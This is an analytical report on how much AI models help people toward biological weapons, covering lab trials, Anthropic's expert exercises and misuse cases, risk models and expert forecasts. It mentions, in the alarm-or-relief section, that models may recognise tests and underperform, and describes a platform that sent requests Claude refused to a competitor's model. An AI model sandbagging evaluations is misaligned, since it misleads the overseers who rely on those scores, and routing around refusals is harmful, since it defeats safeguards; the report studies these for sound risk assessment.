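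The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

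AI users tended to do better on the smaller measures. On growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was slightly wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the team pooled all the tasks, it estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure announced in advance.

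How people used the models helps explain the modest results. AI users asked for their first laboratory materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This is what one would expect if much of the difficulty lay in tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising.

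The trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as finding a laboratory and buying supplies. Participants also never had to combine the steps into one project. The results therefore overstate what a beginner could do alone. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training in biology or a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

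No public trial seems to have measured what AI adds to the work of trained biologists in a laboratory. This is a large gap, because they are best placed to spot a model's mistakes.

### Expert teams

The nearest substitutes are exercises in which Anthropic pairs biologists with skilled language model users and gives them 16 hours to write a research plan. In the exercise it reported in June 2026, six teams used Claude Mythos 5 to work out how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, and the other three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that writing the plans without AI would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

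Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might be nearing the upper threshold. Three months later it gave the same problem to five teams using Mythos 5.1, and the specialists did slightly better. The best generalist team still beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. These results indicate that AI closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on this kind of task, though the ranking means little with so few teams.

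The newest results, from November 2026, appear in Anthropic's system card, the document the company publishes with each new model, and are quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Participants worked on one of two problems, the first involving viruses that infect bacteria and the second rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 people on the first problem and 14 of the 16 on the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

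The participants were talking about speed, while the graders were judging whether the plan would work. A team can produce a report in two days instead of three weeks, and the plan in it can still fail. The graders did estimate that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for the older Mythos 5 was much higher, at 72.5 days, but the tasks were different and such estimates depend heavily on the task, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is less useful.

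People's own opinions of how much AI helped them should also be treated with caution. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less confident that it did. Anthropic's team exercises had no control group to test whether the task really was impossible without the model.

Anthropic also asks experts to rate its models on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Individual ratings vary widely. Of the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the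 model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans. This fits the laboratory results and suggests that trials with novices may underestimate how much AI helps people with training.

### Why a ratio needs its base

Most of these results reach the public as ratios, such as "4.16 times as accurate". A ratio means little without the score of the group that had no AI. The table gives four results from the trials and the highest possible ratio for each, which is 100% divided by the score without AI.

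| Result | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, all core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 15 |
| Laboratory trial, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Novices at a computer, average accuracy | About 5% | About 17% | About 3.4 | 20 |
| Protocol trial with Mythos Preview, share of marks | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

If a company treats a model as dangerous only when it improves people's scores fivefold, and people without AI already score 25%, no model can meet the requirement. Even a perfect score would be only a fourfold improvement. The maximum possible improvement was even smaller for the task of growing cells. If all 77 AI users had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times the rate without AI.

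When the baseline success rate is very low, the ratio is unstable. On the core laboratory tasks, the ratio of 0.79 comes from four successes in the AI group and five in the other group. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the ratio would have been 1.23, and the headlines would have been about AI helping beginners make viruses.

The figure of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues fits a ratio of odds better than a ratio of scores. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a score of about 18%, which is close to what the novices achieved. That is still a big improvement, between three and four times the original score, but a reader who took "4.16 times as accurate" literally would expect nearly 21%.

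The ratio can fall even as models get better. The table gives about 1.7 for Mythos Preview in the protocol trial and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although people using Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures. The two trials had different control groups, and the ratio is lower when the people without AI are more able. A rule based only on reaching a ratio of 2 would have rated the better model as less dangerous.

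Higher marks also don't necessarily mean more working protocols. Any one of the 18 critical failures would ruin the procedure, so a protocol with four of them works no better than one with eight. A model could double people's marks without producing any more working protocols. It could also make a useless protocol usable by removing the last failure, which would raise the mark only slightly.

Anthropic's more recent level for this trial, fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, avoids the ceiling and doesn't depend on who is in the control group. But a fixed level can't show how much of the performance is due to AI, because sufficiently skilled participants might reach it without help. The simplest remedy is to publish both groups' scores alongside any ratio, as Hong and colleagues did.

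Finally, an increase in laboratory success does not translate directly into an equal increase in the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

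### Reading the same results with alarm or relief

The laboratory trial's results can reasonably be read as either reassuring or alarming. About 95% of the beginners with AI access failed, even though they had eight weeks, a well-stocked laboratory and unfiltered use of the best models of the day. But AI users got further at almost every step, and a few beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports both the lack of a significant advantage and a "positive trend" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

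Both readers can also point to the age of the models tested. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The alarmed reader can therefore treat its results as a minimum estimate of how much current models help. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biology is heading for a jump in AI capabilities like the one Anthropic's Mythos brought to cybersecurity, and that policymakers may not know what to count as dangerous when it comes. The reassured reader can reply that models were already beating virologists on written tests when the trial began, yet the large effect experts had predicted did not appear. On this view, if those scores did little for beginners then, slightly higher scores are no reason to expect more help now.

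That reply is convincing about exam scores, but less so about models that can run software, control robots and correct their own work, because the trial's participants had little of that kind of help. The trial is fairly good evidence about beginners using chatbots in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Small samples let each side dismiss results it dislikes. Those who find the laboratory trial too comforting can cite its wide interval, and those who find the June team exercise too frightening can note that it had six teams. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objected that Anthropic's reassuring judgement about the upper threshold may rest on fewer than ten experts. The criticism is fair, but it would apply equally to an alarming judgement based on the same panel. Weak evidence should make both sides less sure of themselves, but it often leaves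 their views unchanged.

A model's score will also be too low if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limit of its work on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This possibility matters for biology tests too. Even versions of Claude without the usual safeguards occasionally refused biology tasks or underperformed on them, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

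An alarmed reader could therefore argue that a low score might hide a dangerous ability. A reassured reader might reply that a model that detects and refuses a disguised request, as three models did in *ABC-Bench*, would also refuse a real attacker. This is reasonable for a filtered commercial model, as long as nobody finds a way around the refusals, but not for a model whose weights are public or stolen.

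Some readers are both alarmed and reassured. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold, and thought it unlikely that such a small improvement would have been enough to reach it. But he wanted to know what score would count as reaching it, and he doubted that the company's methods would give advance warning of the model that eventually does.

There is some evidence that these differences can shrink. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed its forecasters the laboratory results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. Because they saw both at once, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the data and how much from a wish to agree with the group.

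## From a capability to expected harm, and where scientists disagree

To make those estimates, the forecasters had to go well beyond the trial, which measured how many people completed a task. The expected number of deaths also depends on how many people attempt an attack, what else could stop them and how much harm a successful attack would do. Scientists disagree about all of this, but most of all about why attacks have been so rare and whether AI will change that.

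### The chance of getting through every stage

An attack has several stages, from planning to release, and it fails if the attacker fails at any necessary stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. Here is a made-up example with four stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
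| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| AI makes the first stage certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| AI helps with both middle stages | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.009 |
| AI opens a second route through stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0019 |

A model that made the first stage certain would score very well on any test of that stage, but it would only double the overall chance, because the other three stages would be as hard as before. Raising the chance of success at each of the two middle stages from 0.1 to 0.3 would multiply the overall chance by nine, though it looks less impressive because most people would still fail at each stage.

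Most biological tests cover the early stages, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. Anterola and colleagues found that models had already reached the ceiling on some tests of planning, and that there is no agreed way to test AI's contribution to the later, physical stages, where the consequences could be greatest. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the stages where further progress by the models matters least.

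The last row of the table shows why a difficult stage may offer less protection than it seems to. If there are two independent routes through the stage, each with a 0.1 chance of success, an attacker who can try both will fail only if neither works. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which leaves a 0.19 chance of success. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the risk by almost half. Anterola and colleagues think two of the six stages in their own model probably have substitutable routes like this, although they regard the point as unsettled.

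Multiplying the chances for each stage can also give the wrong result if they come from separate tests. Suppose a tenth of one group of volunteers completes stage 2 and a tenth of another group completes stage 3. If success is mostly luck, about one person in a hundred would complete both. If it is mostly talent, the same tenth might complete both, and the overall chance would be 0.01 instead of 0.001. The correct figure for each stage is the chance of success for someone who has already completed the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues also estimate this chance separately for each type of attacker, from novices to state programmes, because a team that has mastered one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next.

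### Three quantities that nobody can observe

Anterola and colleagues conclude that in biology, nobody can observe any of the three quantities in their formula for expected harm. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has watched an attacker go through the whole chain of stages, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but there are no past outcomes to check their estimates against.

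Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen constantly, and victims report them. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Researchers can also let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. In one 32-step simulation, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, while earlier models never did. No biological test covers a whole attack in this way.

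Cyber estimates are still rough. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they had to fill many gaps in their cyber model with their own assumptions. But if a cyber forecast is badly wrong, the record will eventually show it. A biological forecast could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a long time without anyone noticing, because ten years with no man-made epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk were 1% or 0.01%.

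Biology is hard to measure even in work unrelated to weapons. Experts at a roundtable organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain and that results vary between places and environments. They also thought that testing was falling behind AI models' abilities.

### Putting numbers in anyway

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by GovAI researcher Righetti (2025), uses much the same structure as Anterola and colleagues but adds numbers. It considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Attacks by states need a separate analysis.

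The calculation begins with three groups of people: about 150,000 with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those could get past the authorities and other defences, and how many would try in a given year. In this calculation, an attack has about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people.

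Righetti next imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, such a system would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Adding the ability to discover dangerous new viruses would raise expected deaths to 50,000 a year.

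These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the annual chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system, and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Both estimates depend on some of the same uncertain inputs, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which push them up or down together. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that the system might make no difference. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

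The inputs also show where the extra risk comes from. Among PhD biologists, AI doubles the share who could make the virus, from 20% to 40%. Among science graduates, the share rises from 1% to 11%, and Righetti assumes that the share of capable graduates who would try also doubles. Together, these changes multiply the expected number of attempts by capable graduates by 22, before allowing for people the authorities catch. Without the assumption about motivation, the increase would be 11-fold. A laboratory trial could test the assumption about skill, but not whether more graduates would want to make a virus.

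Anterola and colleagues would call these inputs expert judgement rather than measurement, and Righetti says much the same. They disagree more about purpose than about biology. Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that an outside auditor could check, and expert guesses are not enough for that. Righetti wants to help people who will have to make decisions whether or not better evidence arrives. An explicit guess is more useful to them than a hidden one, because a critic can change the input that looks wrong and see whether the result changes. Righetti has put the model online so that readers can do this. Still, a range from 0.15% to 13% is too wide to help in a close case.

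### Is tacit knowledge the main barrier?

Whether a model could ever teach a tenth of science graduates to make a virus depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Many scientists consider the need for this skill the main barrier to biological weapons. If they are right, the middle stages in the worked example are hard because people lack it, and written advice would mostly help with the stages that were already easy.

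The best evidence for this view comes from the history of state weapons programmes. A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory's staff had extensive protocols, samples and government backing, yet production took five years. Part of the delay came from adapting the protocols to a new site, and the rest came from gaps in the staff's knowledge that they could fill only when scientists came to work with them in person. If people in that position could not work from written instructions alone, a novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better.

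The best-known defender of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she discusses how even well-resourced states ran into practical difficulties and failed.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives an example from more ordinary laboratory work that supports her: keeping equipment sterile. Experienced workers notice small signs of contamination that nobody would think to write down. Someone in an improvised laboratory might miss them, lose one batch of cells after another and not understand why for weeks. Problems like this come up at every stage and affect one another.

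Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have been too reassuring because they treat tacit knowledge as a single thing that only a teacher at the bench can pass on. It may instead be a collection of smaller abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step has failed. Even if nobody has written these down, it may be possible to do so, and a language model trained on a huge amount of technical writing might be able to describe many of them.

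Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, who taught himself the chemistry needed to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, explains that he had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on the internet. Besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems, and he recorded how he did it. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses.

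They then talked with three language models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and report that the models gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can do difficult technical work alone. But it is weak evidence of how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who had succeeded. Working with living cells is also very different from making explosives, because cells vary from batch to batch and can die for no obvious reason.

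The Soviet example also has limits. Producing a weapon on an industrial scale for an army is a different job from making a small amount in a laboratory, and the factory's staff could not ask thousands of questions and get instant answers. History is good evidence that written protocols were insufficient then, but weaker evidence about an interactive tool.

Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. If it means "impossible to put into words", then anything a model can explain was never tacit, and Brent and McKelvey are right by definition. But most people who read a perfect explanation of how to ride a bicycle would still fall off at first. The risk depends on how often people succeed after reading the explanation, and how much practice they need.

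The laboratory trial from summer 2025 partly supports each side. Its AI users had newer models than those Brent and McKelvey tested, and most still failed, so good written guidance was not enough for them. But a few people succeeded with neither AI nor a teacher, so the barrier is high but can be overcome, at least in a well-equipped laboratory. The virologists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed gave a median prediction that 30% of beginners would succeed without AI, while the superforecasters' median was 8%. The actual result was about 7%. The virologists may have overestimated beginners because, after years of practice, they had forgotten how hard the skills were to learn.

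### Can AI pass it on?

Even if much of the knowledge can be put into words, a user has to know which answers to trust. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, says in *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the same article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes more generally that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

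Users who can't tell good advice from bad face a real difficulty, but it shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, because people can follow reliable advice without being able to judge it. The difficulty is also smaller for trained biologists, who can reject a bad suggestion and keep a good one. It is greatest when an error stays hidden for days, so that the user can't tell which piece of advice caused the failure.

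The Belfer Center at Harvard University is much more confident in AI's ability to teach. It argues that language models and freely available biological tools can help users do without tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. The written tests make that plausible for diagnosing a problem somebody has already described, but they don't show that a beginner would notice the problem, describe it correctly and have the manual skill to fix it.

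Some sceptics have gone further and questioned whether there was much to worry about. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that the studies were often speculative or limited in their methods, and that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. That reassurance has held up less well than the criticism of the methods. By September 2026, Anthropic was still confident that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could no longer say the same of its current ones.

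### Will robots make the skill unnecessary?

The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* predicts that AI will erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised, even if AI's overall effect is not transformative. Standard procedures leave fewer choices to the person carrying them out, and if robots do the handling, it matters less whether anyone can teach a beginner to do it.

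Anterola and colleagues point to several systems that move in this direction. CRISPR-GPT designs gene-editing experiments and is intended to help non-expert researchers. The Virtual Lab designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19, which experiments then validated. LabOS connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots so they can help during an experiment. Smart glasses could weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection in particular, because a system that can see the bench might detect a mistake before its user does.

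These projects automate parts of legitimate research, mostly for people who already have a laboratory. None of them made a weapon or tried to, and success with a useful protein does not show that the same approach would work at every stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues conclude only that the physical barriers still hold but are weakening. They would treat these barriers as temporary protection and watch for changes in the later stages.

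Automation may also add a barrier. Someone who sends work to an automated laboratory has to go through its owner, who can check the customer's identity and refuse the order, whereas nobody has to approve work at a private bench. Automation could therefore make skill matter less and access matter more, and its effect on risk would depend on how carefully owners check. If they don't check at all, automation could make several difficult stages easier at once, which raised the overall chance ninefold in the worked example.

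### Novices or trained people?

A model that is useless to a beginner might be very useful to a biologist, so estimates of risk also depend on who the attackers would be. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable distinguished risk from diffusion and risk from amplification. Roughly, diffusion gives a dangerous ability to more people, and amplification makes capable people more capable. The experts thought uniform rules were poorly suited to the combination of the two risks.

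The case for concentrating on novices is that there are far more of them than experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could create many more capable people. In Righetti's model, raising the success rate of "others" from 0.1% to 1% adds 1.8 million people who could make a virus, twelve times the total number of PhD biologists.

However, trained people start with a much better chance of success and may already have access to a laboratory. Righetti also assumes that, among those able to make a virus, a PhD biologist is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate without AI. That is a guess about motives, and a reader who assumed the opposite would reach a very different conclusion about which group poses more risk.

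The answer affects which tests to run, because a trial with novices is a poor guide to the danger if it comes mainly from trained people. Anterola and colleagues note that many current tests focus on novices and so provide little evidence about progress towards the companies' upper thresholds.

A scientist's view of tacit knowledge also tends to determine the answer here. Someone who thinks tacit knowledge is essential and that AI can't convey it should worry mostly about people who already have it. Someone who agrees with Brent and McKelvey should worry about a much larger group. Two scientists can therefore both be alarmed by the same model but want safeguards against different users.

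### Five cases of misuse

Data on actual attempts would help settle who the attackers are, and AI companies can see some of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

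| Case | What the users were working on | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, in a project planned for a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research papers |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis, from two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour |
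| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | Help with both, largely without interference from the filters |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research and with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Some of the work had an obvious medical use, such as finding new painkillers. Engadget's headline, "Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research", goes further than this evidence, although the article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

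None of the five is therefore a confirmed attempt to make a weapon. They also can't be used to estimate the rate of attempts, because Anthropic picked them as unusually notable examples and can see only what happens on its own services. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search gives some idea of how common dual-use work is among one group of users, but not of how many people anywhere are trying to cause an epidemic.

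The lack of novices in the table also doesn't show that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic deliberately chose cases in which the users' purpose was hard to judge. It regards openly stated malice as a sign that someone is unsophisticated, and such a person would have been a poor example of the problem it wanted to describe.

The cases do show that trained scientists in state-supported programmes want these models enough to get around restrictions on access. The platform in the first case served dozens of life scientists, and its developers built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days.

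The cases are less informative about uplift. In the second, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly saved the researcher clerical work, and Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher from using stronger models. In the third, Claude wrote the central hypothesis and designed the experiments, much more than clerical help. Even so, writing a grant application in an hour doesn't show that the project would succeed, or that the scientists couldn't have written the application themselves.

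Better monitoring would also not necessarily reveal everyone's intentions. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A company reading their conversations would have seen sincere scientists with a plausible purpose. The disclosure also covers only people who had decided to use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the belief that chatbots make weapons easier to develop could attract people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach. Attempts could then increase even if the belief were false.

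### What experts predict

With so little data on attempts or success, researchers have turned to surveys. These can include knowledgeable people whose views public debate may not represent. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that many of the people who know most work in laboratories or government and don't write about the risk publicly, while advocacy groups have an incentive to concentrate on the worst case.

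The most important forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

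The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the filters) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

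The table sets these results beside the other forecasts.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Annual chance at present | Imagined AI ability | Annual chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by an attack from an individual or very small group | 0.15% | Enables 10% more science graduates to make a virus, and helps to plan attacks | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | The same | 0.6% |
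| 46 experts, 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | Matches the best virology team on a written test | 1.5% |
| 77 forecasters, follow-up survey | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | Makes beginners five times as successful in the laboratory | 0.7% |

The similar numbers are less reassuring than they look because they cover different events. The follow-up survey, for example, counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, while Righetti counted only attacks by very small groups.

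The 2025 survey also has an odd result. Experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI scored highly on a written test, and at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza. With a panel this size, the difference may be noise, but the second scenario would surely be far more dangerous, and experts who had thought carefully about each should have rated it well above the first. They may have taken each scenario as a sign that AI had become very powerful in general.

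A later result supports this suspicion. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts had meant their conditional forecast literally, their estimate of the risk should have risen to about 1.5% at once. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later ran its follow-up survey, the median was still 0.3%. The two groups were not the same, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's score. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasts of what people will think after an AI milestone are a poor guide to what they think when it arrives.

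The medians also don't show how far apart the forecasters were. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of the 77 put the annual chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that killed exactly 100,000 people, 0.005% works out to 5 expected deaths a year and 1% to 1,000. This gap is much wider than the one between Arden's and Brell's scientists in the earlier example, which was enough to produce different rules.

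After seeing the weaker-than-expected trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The gap narrowed, but the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change for a group that had expected AI users to succeed about five times as often as they did. One explanation is that beginners contribute only part of the risk. If they account for a quarter of it, making them five times as dangerous would only double the total, which is close to the increase forecasters predicted for a fivefold improvement in the laboratory.

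It is unclear whose forecasts deserve the most weight. The superforecasters predicted the trial more accurately than the biosecurity experts, and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small. The term "expert" can also be applied loosely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that eight of the 14 biorisk experts in an earlier forecasting tournament were graduate students. But skill at predicting a trial that ends in eight weeks may not carry over to events that might happen once in several centuries, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

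## Specialised biological AI models: which capabilities count as dangerous

These forecasts, like most of the trials before them, concern language models and the people who might learn from them. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological AI models could advance the scientific frontier, whereas chatbots would mainly lower the skill needed to misuse existing science. For example, a chatbot might help more people make an existing virus, while a biological model might help a few capable people design a more dangerous one.

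The companies wrote their thresholds with chatbots in mind. The lower threshold covers help to people with basic training, but such people get no help from software that takes in a protein sequence and returns a column of numbers. Read literally, this threshold would treat almost any biological model as safe, even one that is dangerous in expert hands. The upper threshold, which covers help to expert teams with novel weapons, fits biological models better, but it describes a whole project, and a biological model usually does only one step of the design.

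Tests and safeguards designed for chatbots don't transfer well to specialised biological models. Pannu and colleagues point out that evaluators can't put written questions to a model that doesn't use ordinary language, so they have to set it computational tasks instead. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that existing rules rely on content filters and refusals, which have no obvious equivalent in a program that predicts protein shapes.

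Many developers of biological models are academics, who have no safety framework and whose profession rewards them for publishing code and weights. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules tailored to language models might work less well for biological models, which take less computing power to train and are often open source. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that full open release lets users remove any safeguards that developers build in.

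### A list of capabilities

In 2024 the US government updated its policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could serve both good and harmful ends, and listed the experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment. Biologists had been arguing for decades over what such a list should include. Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome on the list with the AI capability that could bring it about.

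The first category has nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen more virulent or more resistant to treatment. The second has four, all concerning pathogens with pandemic potential: making one spread more easily between people, making one cause worse disease, making one evade human immunity, and recreating a dangerous pathogen that has been eradicated or could start a pandemic. Evaluators should test for the second category first, because a transmissible virus, unlike a toxin, can spread beyond the people first exposed to it.

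The list is made up of abilities rather than organisms. Biotechnology increasingly moves traits from one organism to another, and a regulator working from a list of named pathogens has no rule for a pathogen that isn't on it. Such lists do make rules clear, and Pannu and colleagues would keep them for uses like export control.

Each capability would then get a standard test, a threshold set in advance and a response for any model that crosses it. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a developer that has already built a model has a strong incentive to judge a disappointing result acceptable.

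Pannu and colleagues define such a threshold as a decision about how much added capability poses an unacceptable risk, but they don't propose any. Setting one is hard because a description like "design transmissibility characteristics" identifies a kind of ability but not how much of it is too much. A model that did slightly better than guesswork would have the ability in some sense. In May 2025 they considered only one of their examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated.

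These capabilities are hard to test safely. Somebody has to make a designed virus to find out whether it works, which could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which test a model on a safer task instead. A proxy is useful only if skill at the safer task predicts skill at the dangerous one, and nobody has shown this for most of the listed capabilities.

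### Rating the tools that exist

The Global Risk Index, published in September 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, takes a more practical approach by rating tools that people can already use. The team searched the literature, asked experts and found 1,131 tools made by developers in 76 countries. The tools fall into eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. The team then picked a varied set of 57 of the most advanced tools and scored each both on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability.

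| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

According to Zakaria, over 60% of the 13 Red tools are open source, which means at least eight. Most of the 57 tools came out in the 18 months before the research.

"Nearly one in four" applies only to the tools that the team selected for being at the frontier. Thirteen out of 1,131 is about 1%, but that is a minimum, because nobody fully assessed the thousand or so tools outside that selection.

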